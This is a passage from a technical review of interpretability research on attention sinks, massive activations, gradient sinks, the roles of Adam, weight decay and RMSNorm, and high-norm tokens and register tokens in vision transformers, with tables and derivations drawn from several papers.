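Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, worked out when each case occurs. They compared a head in which every token attends only to itself with one that spreads its attention evenly, and approximated the average cosine similarity between tokens in the result. Let $W$ be the product of the head's output and value matrices, and let $\beta$ be the size of the residual stream relative to its normalized copy. Let $B$ be the covariance of a token's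 deviation from the average token, minus the covariance between two different tokens' deviations. If tokens tend to point in similar directions, as they usually do, then

$$\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(BW)>0 \ \Rightarrow\ \text{similarity rises as attention becomes more even},$$

$$\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(BW)+\mathrm{tr}(BW^\top W)<0 \ \Rightarrow\ \text{similarity falls}.$$

Subtracting half the average corresponds to $W=-\tfrac12 I$. With $\beta=1$, the second expression is then $-\tfrac14\mathrm{tr}(B)$, which is negative, so similarity falls.

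Similarity rose in most heads of the trained language models measured. This is better evidence for over-mixing than the Gemma test because it does not involve removing a token the model was trained with. The evidence is still incomplete because the weights were learned in models that already had sinks. A model trained without sinks might learn value matrices that counteract the mixing.

A head can also avoid mixing without a sink. If every token attends only to itself, no information moves between tokens, and the head acts like a feed-forward block. Súkeník and colleagues found that such heads are common in trained models, though less common than sinks. They proved that, in a wide range of settings, a head needs smaller weights to form a sink than to make tokens attend to themselves. Training usually penalizes large weights, so it would favor sinks. The need to limit mixing therefore cannot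 explain sinks by itself, but it could when combined with the smaller weights they need.

### Larger models have more sinks

Barbero and colleagues tested their prediction about model size on the three Llama 3.1 models. They measured the sink rate on the first 64 tokens of 170 texts, with a threshold of 0.8.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Sink rate at threshold 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46 |
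| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78 |

The increase fits the over-mixing account, but depth and the number of heads grow together in these models, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The no-op argument could also explain the increase. If larger models have more specialized heads, a larger share of their heads will not be needed for a given text.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the number and size of attention heads in 7-billion-parameter models that they trained. Increasing the number of heads per layer from 8 to 32, with each head's size fixed, raised the sink rate from 37.1 to 46.0 percent at a threshold of 0.3. When they instead fixed the total size, the rate was 11.0 percent with 512 small heads and 52.1 percent with 16 large ones. The size of the heads therefore mattered more than their number. They suggest that a larger head has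 more room to keep the sink's key apart from other keys. This would affect how easily a model can form a sink, not how much it needs one.

### Two experiments on context length

To test the prediction about length, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks. The sink rate was much higher for longer texts and eventually leveled off. All the models reached a similar loss.

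Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied which positions counted toward the training loss in their 7-billion-parameter models. In some runs, they kept the early positions in the text but excluded the model's predictions there from the loss.

| Positions that counted | Sink rate (%) | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3 | 10.6 | 4,442 |
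| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0 | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0 | 10.1 | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0 | 10.1 | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2 | 10.6 | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 30,634 |

They conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, because a sink lets a head attend to nearby tokens and ignore distant ones. The models trained only on late positions had the fewest sinks, but they should have had the most if sinks protected a model against the mixing that comes with long contexts.

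This conclusion goes beyond the measurement. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured every sink rate on 64-token texts, and the models in the last four rows never had to predict anything at those positions. Their heads may behave differently 2,000 tokens into a text. In three of these four runs, the massive activations also grew about tenfold. That would be odd if the models no longer used the tokens that carry them, though sinks and massive activations can occur separately.

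The results conflict less than they seem to. Barbero and colleagues varied the maximum length, as in the first three rows of the table, whereas the minimum varies in the last four. The sink rate of the larger models hardly changed from 256 to 4,096 tokens, which is compatible with a rate that rises at first and then levels off. The results do disagree about very short contexts, where the small models had almost no sinks at 128 tokens and the large ones had a sink rate of 42 percent at 256.

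Doubling the length seems unlikely to explain this by itself. The larger models have nearly 60 times as many parameters and trained on more data. The paper's text gives 100 billion tokens, but the listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, amount to only 10 billion. Sinks also strengthen during training, and doubling the larger models' training data raised the sink rate from 46.0 to 63.3 percent. Training of the small models may have stopped too early, especially on short texts.

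A decisive experiment would train models of one size until their sink rates stop rising, and would independently vary the maximum length and the first position that counts toward the loss. It would measure the similarity between ordinary tokens, and measure attention from early and late tokens separately. If sinks limit mixing, models trained only on late positions should still have strong sinks there, and blocking those sinks should make the ordinary tokens more alike. If sinks serve short-range prediction, they should be weak at every position in these models. A first step that takes little compute would be to remeasure the existing 7-billion-parameter models using attention from tokens beyond position 2,048.

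### Massive activations and compression in the middle layers

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues extend the over-mixing account to massive activations. They start from a compression valley, a stretch of middle layers in which the tokens' vectors seem to occupy only a few directions. To measure it, they stack the vectors of all tokens into a matrix $X$ with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ and compute the entropy

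$$H(X)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}.$$

The entropy is high if the vectors spread over many directions and close to zero if one direction dominates.

They prove that one very long vector makes the entropy low. Let $M$ be the squared length of the BOS token's vector and $R$ the sum of the others' squared lengths. Then $\sigma_1^2\ge M$, so $p_1\ge M/(M+R)$. If the BOS token's vector has length 1,000 and 99 other vectors have length 10, then $p_1$ is at least 0.99 and the entropy is at most 0.10, out of a possible 4.6.

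In six models from 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the BOS token's vector became very long at about the layer where the entropy fell and sinks appeared. In Llama 3 8B, the entropy normally falls to 0.02, but it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 under the intervention that kept the sink rate at zero. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three phases: the first fifth of the layers mixes information broadly, the middle layers compress it and mostly stop mixing, and roughly the last 15 percent refine individual tokens with sharply focused attention.

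However, the measured compression is little evidence of how similar the ordinary tokens are. In the example above, the other 99 vectors could all be perpendicular to one another and the entropy would still be 0.10, compared with 4.6 without the BOS token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the length of the BOS token's vector accounts for nearly all of the effect. The valley is therefore not a form of over-mixing, although both involve a matrix of nearly rank 1. The long vector even increases the vectors' distance from their average, which Barbero and colleagues use to measure rank collapse.

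The better evidence for reduced mixing comes from the attention weights. Their entropy, which is high when a token attends broadly, dropped from 0.7 or more in the first layers to 0.3 or 0.4 after massive activations appeared. In some models, however, sinks persisted after an intervention had undone the compression. Barbero and colleagues also describe the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models as the more active ones, which seems to contradict the three phases. This may be because they used a threshold of 0.8, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used 0.3.

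According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens. This second limit matters because attention moved from ordinary tokens to the sink brings in the sink's value vector. As the example with a sink value of 100 showed, a large shared addition can obscure the differences between tokens.

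An intervention supports this division. When the researchers suppressed massive activations entirely, they could restore the sinks by removing the sink token's value vector. This suggests that models use massive activations partly to make a sink harmless, and that sinks can form without them if something else makes the sink harmless. If massive activations were needed only to attract attention, removing a value vector should not have brought the sinks back.

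### From widespread to useful

Barbero and colleagues looked for a use for sinks because they reasoned that sinks must do something important, since they are widespread and nobody built them in. It is largely true that sinks are widespread, but counting models overstates the evidence, because models that inherit the same design are far from independent observations.

The second premise is true only in the narrow sense that nobody programmed sinks. Engineers chose softmax and the causal mask, both of which favor sinks, and these shared choices may be enough to explain why sinks are so common.

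Concluding from these premises that sinks are useful also assumes that gradient descent produces only what lowers the loss. Gradient descent changes all weights together, so a useless pattern can arise as a side effect of a useful change and persist if it does little harm. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized biologists who made the same kind of inference by assuming that every trait of an organism must be an adaptation. In the experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, badly chosen training settings mostly produced fewer sinks, which might suggest that sinks help.

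But a model can have more sinks and make worse predictions. When they kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it to a tenth of its peak, the sink rate rose from 46.0 to 56.8 percent while perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7.

Even if sinks are useful, how common they are does not show what they are useful for. Some other model designs predict text about as well with far fewer sinks, so limiting mixing cannot strictly require them. One-layer models also form sinks, although a single layer has no repeated mixing to prevent. They do so in the copying task of Guo and colleagues and in the trigger task for which Ran-Milo proved that a single head needs a sink. Over-mixing may explain why deeper models have more sinks, but it cannot be the only reason that sinks form.

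## Why training produces such large values

Keeping heads inactive and limiting mixing are possible reasons for a sink, but neither explains why the sink token's values reach the thousands. In a pre-norm model, every block receives a normalized copy of the residual stream, so beyond a certain point the length of a token's vector hardly affects what the blocks compute. If the two massive activations in Llama 2 7B were ten times smaller, their normalized values would be almost the same.

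Length does have an indirect effect, because each block adds to the vector and the same addition turns a longer vector less. An addition of length 20 at right angles turns a vector of length 3,000 by 0.4 degrees and one of length 300 by about 4 degrees. A very long vector could therefore help keep the sink's key stable through the middle layers. But researchers have recently looked for the main cause in the backward pass, which computes how the loss would change with each number inside the model.

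### Gradients that collect at the sink

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that the sink token's large values are a response to gradients that pile up there. In one head, the output at token $t$ is $o_t=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}v_j$. A small change in the sink's value vector $v_s$ changes each later output by $\alpha_{ts}$ times as much, so by the chain rule

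$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}\alpha_{ts}\,\nabla_{o_t}\mathcal L,$$

where $\nabla$ denotes the gradient of the loss $\mathcal L$ with respect to a vector. The attention weights that carry the sink's value forward to later tokens also carry those tokens' gradients back to the sink.

Suppose that each of 1,000 tokens gives the sink a weight of 0.9. If their gradients are identical, the sink's gradient is 900 times as long as any one of them. If the gradients have equal lengths but unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the factor is about 28. Each of the other tokens receives a total weight of only about 0.1 on average.

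The paper proves bounds that cover both cases. Let $M$ be the sum of the weights $\alpha_{ts}$ and $S$ the sum of their squares, which are 900 and 810 in the example. If the later gradients have the same mean $\mu$, a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ and a covariance between tokens of at most $\rho$, then

$$M^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2\ \le\ \mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L\rVert^2\ \le\ M^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2S+\rho\,(M^2-S).$$

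Gradients also collect at the sink's key, though less strongly. They do not collect at its query, because a query affects only its own token's output. The first token's query gradient is exactly zero, since its attention weight on itself is 1 whatever its query is.

Chen, Lin and Yao call a token where gradients concentrate a gradient sink. To measure the effect, they divided the length of the gradient at the first token's normalized vector by the average length at the next 31 tokens. The median ratio over layers was typically between 10 and 100, both in small models that they trained themselves and in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B. For the last four, they computed gradients on the finished models, which may differ from those during the original training.

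The causal mask would produce some concentration even without a sink, because more tokens can attend to early tokens than to late ones. If attention were spread evenly over 2,048 tokens, the ratio for value gradients would be between about 1.6 and 4.3, depending on how closely the later gradients agree. The measured ratios are well above this range.

### How a long vector weakens the gradient

To reach the residual stream, these gradients must pass back through RMSNorm. Write $f$ for RMSNorm and $J(x)$ for the matrix of its derivatives at $x$. Since $f(cx)=f(x)$ for any positive number $c$, differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives $c\,J(cx)=J(x)$, and therefore

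$$J(cx)=\frac{1}{c}\,J(x).$$

A vector ten times as long passes back a tenth of the gradient. Chen, Lin and Yao state this as a bound. If $g_{\max}$ is the magnitude of the largest learned gain and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the coordinates, then

$$\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal L\rVert\le\frac{g_{\max}}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\lVert\nabla_{f(x)}\mathcal L\rVert.$$

Their measurements fit this explanation. The attention blocks magnified gradients most at first tokens with very long vectors, and RMSNorm shrank gradients most at the same tokens. As a result, the gradient in the residual stream usually had about the same length before and after each block. They conclude that massive activations keep the sink's gradients from growing out of control.

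This conclusion does not explain why training lengthens the vector. A long vector may have a stabilizing effect, but gradient descent lowers the loss, not the size of the gradients. The geometry of RMSNorm may explain the growth. Lengthening $x$ does not change the output of RMSNorm, so the gradient that comes back through it is perpendicular to $x$. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step perpendicular to a vector always makes it longer, and a larger gradient produces a larger step. The vector at a gradient sink would then keep growing until its length had weakened the gradient. This is a conjecture, and the argument applies directly only to plain gradient descent, which few language models use.

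### Weakening the gradient by other means

If large activations are a response to these gradients, they should shrink when something else weakens the gradients first. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this with a modification called V-scale, which replaces each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat v=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v.$$

Each head has its own learned constant $C$. V-scale mainly affects the sink, because the sink's value vector is short. If $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is a tenth of $C$, the part of the gradient perpendicular to $v$ shrinks to 9 percent of its original size and the part along $v$ to 26 percent. If $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is ten times $C$, both parts stay within 10 percent of their original size.

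They trained models of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters with and without V-scale. In the 0.3-billion model, V-scale reduced the median gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. In the two larger models, the sinks stayed strong and grew slightly stronger in some layers, while the first token's vector became clearly shorter. The outputs of the feed-forward blocks shrank most, although V-scale does not act on them directly.

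V-scale also shortens value vectors in the forward pass, which could have caused the change. The researchers therefore trained a control model with 0.3 billion parameters, leaving the forward values unchanged and applying the V-scale formula only to the gradients. The first token's vector shrank by a similar amount, and substantial sinks remained. This is the most informative result in the paper because the control model makes the same forward computation as an ordinary one. If a very long vector were necessary in the forward pass to keep the sink's key stable, it should have been necessary in the control model too.

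The control shows that large activations depend on the gradients that pass through the sink's value vectors, but not that they form in order to weaken those gradients. The same gradients also help train the early blocks that write the large values, so weakening them may remove the signal that builds those values. The evidence is limited to small models, the largest of which was trained on 26 billion tokens. Because the experiments measured the length of the first token's whole vector, the results strictly concern high-norm tokens rather than single extreme coordinates.

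Gated attention weakens the same gradients. It multiplies each head's output by learned factors between 0 and 1, and Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, show that the backward pass applies those factors too:

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}\alpha_{ts}\,\Gamma_t\,\nabla_{\tilde o_t}\mathcal L.$$

Here $\tilde o_t$ is the gated output, and $\Gamma_t$ is a diagonal matrix of the factors for token $t$. If all the factors were 0.1 in the example of 1,000 tokens, the sink's gradient would be at most 90 times as long as a single later gradient, compared with 900 times without gates.

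Kim and colleagues trained two models with the design of Pythia-410m, one with gates and one without.

| Measure for the first token | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention weight | 0.084 | 0.013 |
| Value gradient relative to other tokens | 25.40 | 5.67 |
| Largest activation | 320.0 | 67.4 |

The smaller attention weight is what the first token would get if attention were spread evenly over a text of 512 tokens. The sink and its gradient both weakened, so this comparison cannot show which change made the activations shrink. A separate test on a gated model of about a billion parameters held the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed and calculated the first token's value gradient with and without the gates. The gates alone made it much smaller across the layers. That confirms the formula, but V-scale is a better test of what causes large activations because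 it leaves the sinks in place.

### Weight decay and the limit to growth

The bound from RMSNorm gives the minimum length a vector needs to keep the gradient below a given size. It does not explain why growth stops, because any longer vector would also satisfy it. McClendon and colleagues attribute the stopping point to weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

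They continued training a 51-million-parameter model from a checkpoint near the peak. Without weight decay, the median magnitude of its activations kept rising. With weight decay, the median fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate and by 18 percent when the learning rate decreased as usual. The massive activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it leveled off instead of falling. The direct evidence that weight decay turns growth into decline is therefore about typical activations.

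For the massive activation, the evidence comes from runs with different decay coefficients $\lambda$. The activation peaked earlier with stronger decay, and without decay it did not peak before training ended. The peak magnitude was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling $\lambda$ roughly halved it.

A simple balance accounts for this exponent. Suppose that a massive activation of magnitude $m$ is proportional to the size of the weights that write it, that the loss makes it grow at a rate of $c/m$, and that weight decay shrinks it at a rate of $\lambda m$. Growth then stops when

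$$\frac{c}{m}=\lambda m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}.$$

McClendon and colleagues chose the form $c/m$ to match the measured peaks, so the exponent is not an independent prediction. But a growth rate of $c/m$ also implies that the weights grow with the square root of training time before decay matters, which they did.

The balance does not explain the decline after the peak. In the run with $\lambda=0.1$, the norm of the weights that write the massive activation kept growing during the decline, from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of weight fell, for unknown reasons, from 4.2 to 3.2.

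Weight decay also strongly affects larger models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the training settings of their 7-billion-parameter models one at a time. The setting $\beta_2$ controls how long the size of past gradients influences the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

| Training setting | Perplexity | Sink rate (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
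| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8 | 12,275 |
| Learning rate × ¼ | 11.8 | 18.6 | 1,447 |
| Learning rate × 2 | 10.0 | 51.5 | 3,773 |
| Learning rate × 4 | 10.2 | 39.2 | 2,723 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 10.1 | 49.0 | 2,832 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 10.7 | 20.9 | 1,855 |
| Twice the training data | 9.5 | 63.3 | 1,848 |

The size of the activations does not simply follow the strength of the sinks. The largest activation more than tripled without weight decay while the sink rate fell, and it halved with twice the training data while the sink rate rose. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that once a few coordinates dominate the normalized vector, further growth in the activations adds little to the sink.

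The drop with more training data is consistent with values rising and then declining under weight decay. Other models behave differently. Ling-mini's peak, for example, was still growing between 5 and 20 trillion tokens.

### Why only a few coordinates

Gradients depend on the vector's length, not on how that length is spread across its coordinates. Two massive activations give the sink token's vector in Llama 2 7B a length of about 3,000. If all 4,096 coordinates had a magnitude of about 46, the vector would be just as long and weaken gradients just as much, but no single value would stand out.

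McClendon and colleagues confirmed that the gradient's length depends on the length of the whole vector. In their 51-million-parameter model, they removed large coordinates of the sink token's vector one at a time and multiplied the length of the gradient by the root mean square of the vector. The product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, and removing the largest coordinate had no special effect. Gradient sinks may thus explain why the sink token's vector is long, but something else must concentrate that length in a few coordinates.

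The concentration is puzzling because the residual stream seems to have no preferred coordinates. Every block reads it through one matrix and writes to it through another. Someone could rotate all the vectors in the stream, adjust these matrices to match, and get a model with the same outputs. The rotation would spread a massive activation in one coordinate over thousands of coordinates.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated what breaks this symmetry in a model with 200 million parameters. It measured the kurtosis of each token's coordinates, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. The kurtosis was far above 3 in an ordinary model, but almost exactly 3 after the same vectors were randomly rotated.

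LayerNorm was the first suspected cause because it has a separate gain for each coordinate. But the extreme values were, if anything, more pronounced in a model with a single gain for all coordinates. Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might favor particular coordinates. Rotating the trained single-gain model barely affected its predictions, so its forward pass does not depend on particular coordinates.

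Two further models applied fixed random rotations wherever a block read from or wrote to the stream. Both trained as well as the original, and kurtosis in the stream itself stayed at about 3. In the model where all blocks used the same rotation, extreme values appeared in the rotated coordinates that the blocks worked in. These values almost vanished in the other model, where every read and write had its own rotation. The extreme values therefore form along the axes in which the blocks' weights are stored, and mostly when many blocks share those axes.

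The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If two weights have gradients of 3 and 4, Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the whole gradient lies along the first one, as (5, 0), Adam's first step follows that axis, which is the direction (3, 4) in the old coordinates. Plain gradient descent steps in that direction whichever axes are used.

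Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had not trained a model without Adam, so they blamed it only provisionally. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) followed up in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* by comparing Adam with plain gradient descent, and concluded that Adam is the cause.

The extreme values in the 200-million-parameter model were much milder than massive activations. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah counted any value above 6, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded that threshold somewhere in the test texts. McClendon and colleagues link Adam to the sink more directly. In Pythia-410m, they estimated how fast the weights that produce the sink's large coordinates would grow from the loss alone. With the raw gradients, the rate was about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01, so these weights should have shrunk. After Adam's division, the rate was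 above 0.01 for the large coordinates and close to zero for randomly chosen ones.

Adam apparently sustains the large coordinates by magnifying small but persistent gradients, but it does not determine which coordinates become largest. These differ between random seeds, and in one copy of Pythia-410m the final top three were already the top three after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. Large coordinates that later collapsed had grown at rates similar to those that stayed large, so it remains unexplained why some last and others do not.

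### Training without Adam

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style model on a trillion tokens and got no massive activations. They replaced Adam with Muon for everything except the embeddings. Muon computes the step for a weight matrix from its whole gradient. If the gradient has singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon uses approximately $UV^\top$ for the step. Rotating the gradient rotates the step in the same way, so Muon does not favor any coordinate.

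They also gave RMSNorm a single gain for all coordinates and added two learned matrices, one after the embeddings and one before the output, which spread out any extreme values that Adam produced in the embeddings. To separate the effects of the changes, they did shorter training runs on 100 billion tokens and measured excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3).

| Training | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
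| Muon | 1,575.12 |
| Muon with one of the other changes | 66.69 or 703.23, depending on the change |
| Muon with both other changes | 0.04 |

Changing the optimizer alone made little difference. No run combined Adam with both other changes, so the comparison does not show that replacing Adam was necessary. The single-gain model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained with Adam still had extreme values, which suggests that changing the gains alone is not enough without Muon.

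Attention sinks persisted in the trillion-token model. In the heads with sinks, the large values in queries and keys were spread over many coordinates instead of a few. Training a model this way and measuring the length of the sink token's whole vector would help test the gradient-sink account. If gradients cause long vectors and Adam only concentrates their length in a few coordinates, the sink token's vector should still be unusually long, with its length spread over many coordinates.

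### What remains of the architectural explanation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the joint appearance of sinks and massive activations an architectural artifact. The training experiments rule out the strongest version of this claim, that the standard design forces massive activations to form. The model that Park and colleagues trained can be converted into an ordinary Llama model, because RMSNorm with a single gain is the same as ordinary RMSNorm with all gains equal, and the extra matrices can be multiplied into the embedding and output matrices after training. The standard design can therefore represent a model without massive activations. This one is not noticeably worse than the model trained with Adam, averaging 41.4 percent on ten benchmarks after 100 billion tokens, compared with 41.5 percent.

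Adding a loss term can have a similar effect without changing the model's design. *TWEO* (2026) reports that such a term reduced extreme values from more than 10,000 to less than 20. The paper attributes the extreme values to weights that point in nearly the same direction. These weights resemble the aligned rows that feed-forward blocks use to write massive activations.

A weaker claim still holds, namely that several design choices make a long vector at the sink token likely under ordinary training. The causal mask and softmax favor a sink at the first token, and gradients then flow back to that token through the attention weights. Pre-norm lets the residual stream grow without limit, with little harm to the forward pass, and weakens the gradient as the vector gets longer. Separate gains for each coordinate also seem to contribute, since Muon with the usual gains still produced extreme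 values. The size of the values depends heavily on weight decay, their concentration in a few coordinates probably depends on Adam, and the choice of coordinates varies with the random seed.

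## High-norm image tokens and the storage of information

A first-token sink in a language model cannot store anything about the text because the causal mask stops it from attending to later tokens. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each into a token, and adds a class token whose final vector serves as a summary of the whole image. It has no causal mask, so a sink token can also gather information from the entire image. Whether the token gathers this information and whether the network uses it are separate questions.

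### High-norm patches in DINOv2

Meta trained the image models DINO and DINOv2 without labels. Darcet and colleagues noticed a problem with DINOv2 because LOST, a method that finds objects from a model's patch vectors, worked well with DINO but poorly with DINOv2. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, most patches had final vectors with norms below 100, while a few had norms roughly ten times as large as usual. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37 percent of patches exceeded it, or about six in an image of 256 patches.

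High-norm patches closely resemble their neighbors at the input and lie mostly in uniform background, such as sky. Their norms rise above those of other patches around layer 15, and only after the first third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, only the three largest developed them. Model size does not fully explain them, however, because they also appear in smaller models of OpenCLIP, trained to match images with captions, and DeiT-III, trained on labeled images.

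Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes to find out what the high-norm patches contain. A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a property from a single token's vector. The table shows how well the probes recovered a patch's position and pixels and identified the subject of the whole image. ImageNet has 1,000 general categories, while the last two columns cover specific aircraft and car models.

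| Token | Position (% correct) | Pixel error | ImageNet (%) | Aircraft (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 41.7 | 18.38 | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 |
| High-norm patch | 22.8 | 25.23 | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 |
| Class token | – | – | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 |

A patch of plain background contains almost no information about which car is in the picture, so the information in its high-norm token must have come from other tokens through attention. The advantage of high-norm tokens over ordinary patches is much smaller on ImageNet, where ordinary patches also contain much information about the whole image.

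Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models learn to recognize redundant patches, discard their local content, and use them to store, process and retrieve global information. The probes show only that the information is present. Removing a high-norm token would show whether the network needs the token, but the network might need only a part that is the same for every image. Researchers can test whether the network uses the stored information by replacing the token's vector with that of the corresponding token from another image, which keeps the constant part and changes the rest.

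### Register tokens

If high-norm patches appear because the model uses them to store global information, they should disappear when it has other tokens for that purpose. Darcet and colleagues therefore added register tokens to the input. Each register starts from the same learned vector for every image and is discarded at the end. They trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models with and without registers, and adding registers eliminated the high-norm patches in all three.

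One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts in DINOv2, but ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more, and the researchers used four. With registers, DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3 to 84.8 percent, and its score on segmentation, the task of labeling each part of an image, rose from 46.6 to 47.9. LOST's score with DINOv2 rose far more, from 35.3 to 55.4 on one set of photographs. It also rose with DeiT-III, from 11.7 to 27.1, but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1.

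The experiment shows that a spare token can take over whatever the high-norm patches do, but not that those patches store anything. If the network only needed a sink that adds nothing, or one that adds the same vector for every image, registers would take over from the patches just as well.

### Moving the high norms without retraining

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to move the high norms in existing models. In a Base-size OpenCLIP model, the norms jump after the feed-forward block of layer 6. Fewer than ten of that block's hidden units had consistently high activations on high-norm patches, and the ones they plotted were active on all such patches and almost nowhere else.

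To find these "register neurons", they averaged each hidden unit's activation over the high-norm positions in many images and took the ten units with the highest averages. They then copied each unit's largest activation to a chosen position and set the unit to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention moved to the new position. They could also arrange several high-norm patches in a heart shape.

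They could also move the high norms onto an extra token that started as a vector of zeros. This test-time register left the model's ImageNet accuracy at 71.3 percent, whereas setting the register neurons to zero without providing a new location lowered accuracy by about 20 percent. The network therefore depends on high-norm tokens, but their location hardly matters. This suggests that training places them in the background because little is lost there.

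Moving a high norm onto a patch also hides the patch's content. Jiang and colleagues used this to defend against typographic attacks, in which someone puts a misleading word into a picture. Moving the high norms onto the patches containing the word improved robustness by 43 percent.

In a Large DINOv2 model, a probe on the test-time register identified the ImageNet category correctly 84.5 percent of the time. Accuracy was the same for the original high-norm patches, 85.6 percent for the class token, and 73.3 percent for a patch from the center of the image. The register had no content of its own, so it must have acquired this information inside the network.

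However, Jiang and colleagues also report that an attention bias not tied to any token can replace the high-norm tokens. If that bias is the same for every image, it cannot hold information about a particular image. The damage from removing the high norms would then come mainly from losing something constant across images.

### Which findings hold in other models

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiments on more models. It counted the 2 percent of tokens with the largest norms in each model as high-norm, even if no token clearly stood out. DINOv2-S, the Small version, has no clear outliers, so it serves as a comparison. Swin and PVT are hierarchical transformers, which process an image at progressively lower resolution. Each cell gives the result for ordinary tokens, followed by the result for high-norm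 tokens.

| Model | Position (% correct) | Pixel error | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100.0 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

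The finding about global information is well supported in ordinary vision transformers. In the three with clear outliers, high-norm tokens score 10 to 18 points higher on ImageNet than ordinary tokens. The difference is negligible in DINOv2-S and reversed in PVT-b2.

High-norm tokens also have a larger pixel error in every model except Swin-S, but the loss of positional information is clear only in DINOv2-G. Baxevanakis and colleagues count OpenCLIP-B as confirming this loss. In that model, however, position is predicted correctly slightly more often from high-norm tokens than from ordinary ones, though the predictions are farther off on average. Predictions from both kinds of token are poor in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, so there is little positional information to lose. The perfect score in PVT-b2 would be expected if its high-norm tokens always occurred in the same place.

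The link to redundant patches also depends on the architecture. It holds in DINOv2-G, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, is weak in Swin-S and is absent in PVT-b2. Model size matters less than the original paper suggested. Several models with fewer than 300 million parameters have high-norm tokens, and OpenCLIP-B has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also object that Darcet and colleagues treat high-norm tokens and artifacts in attention maps as the same thing. In the Large version of DINOv2, they found patches that received a lot of attention from the class token but did not have high norms. The distinction is sound, but this example may result from measuring norms after the last block. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) reports that norms in this model drop sharply there. One block earlier,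 the background patches with the most attention had an average norm of 523, compared with 54 for other background patches.

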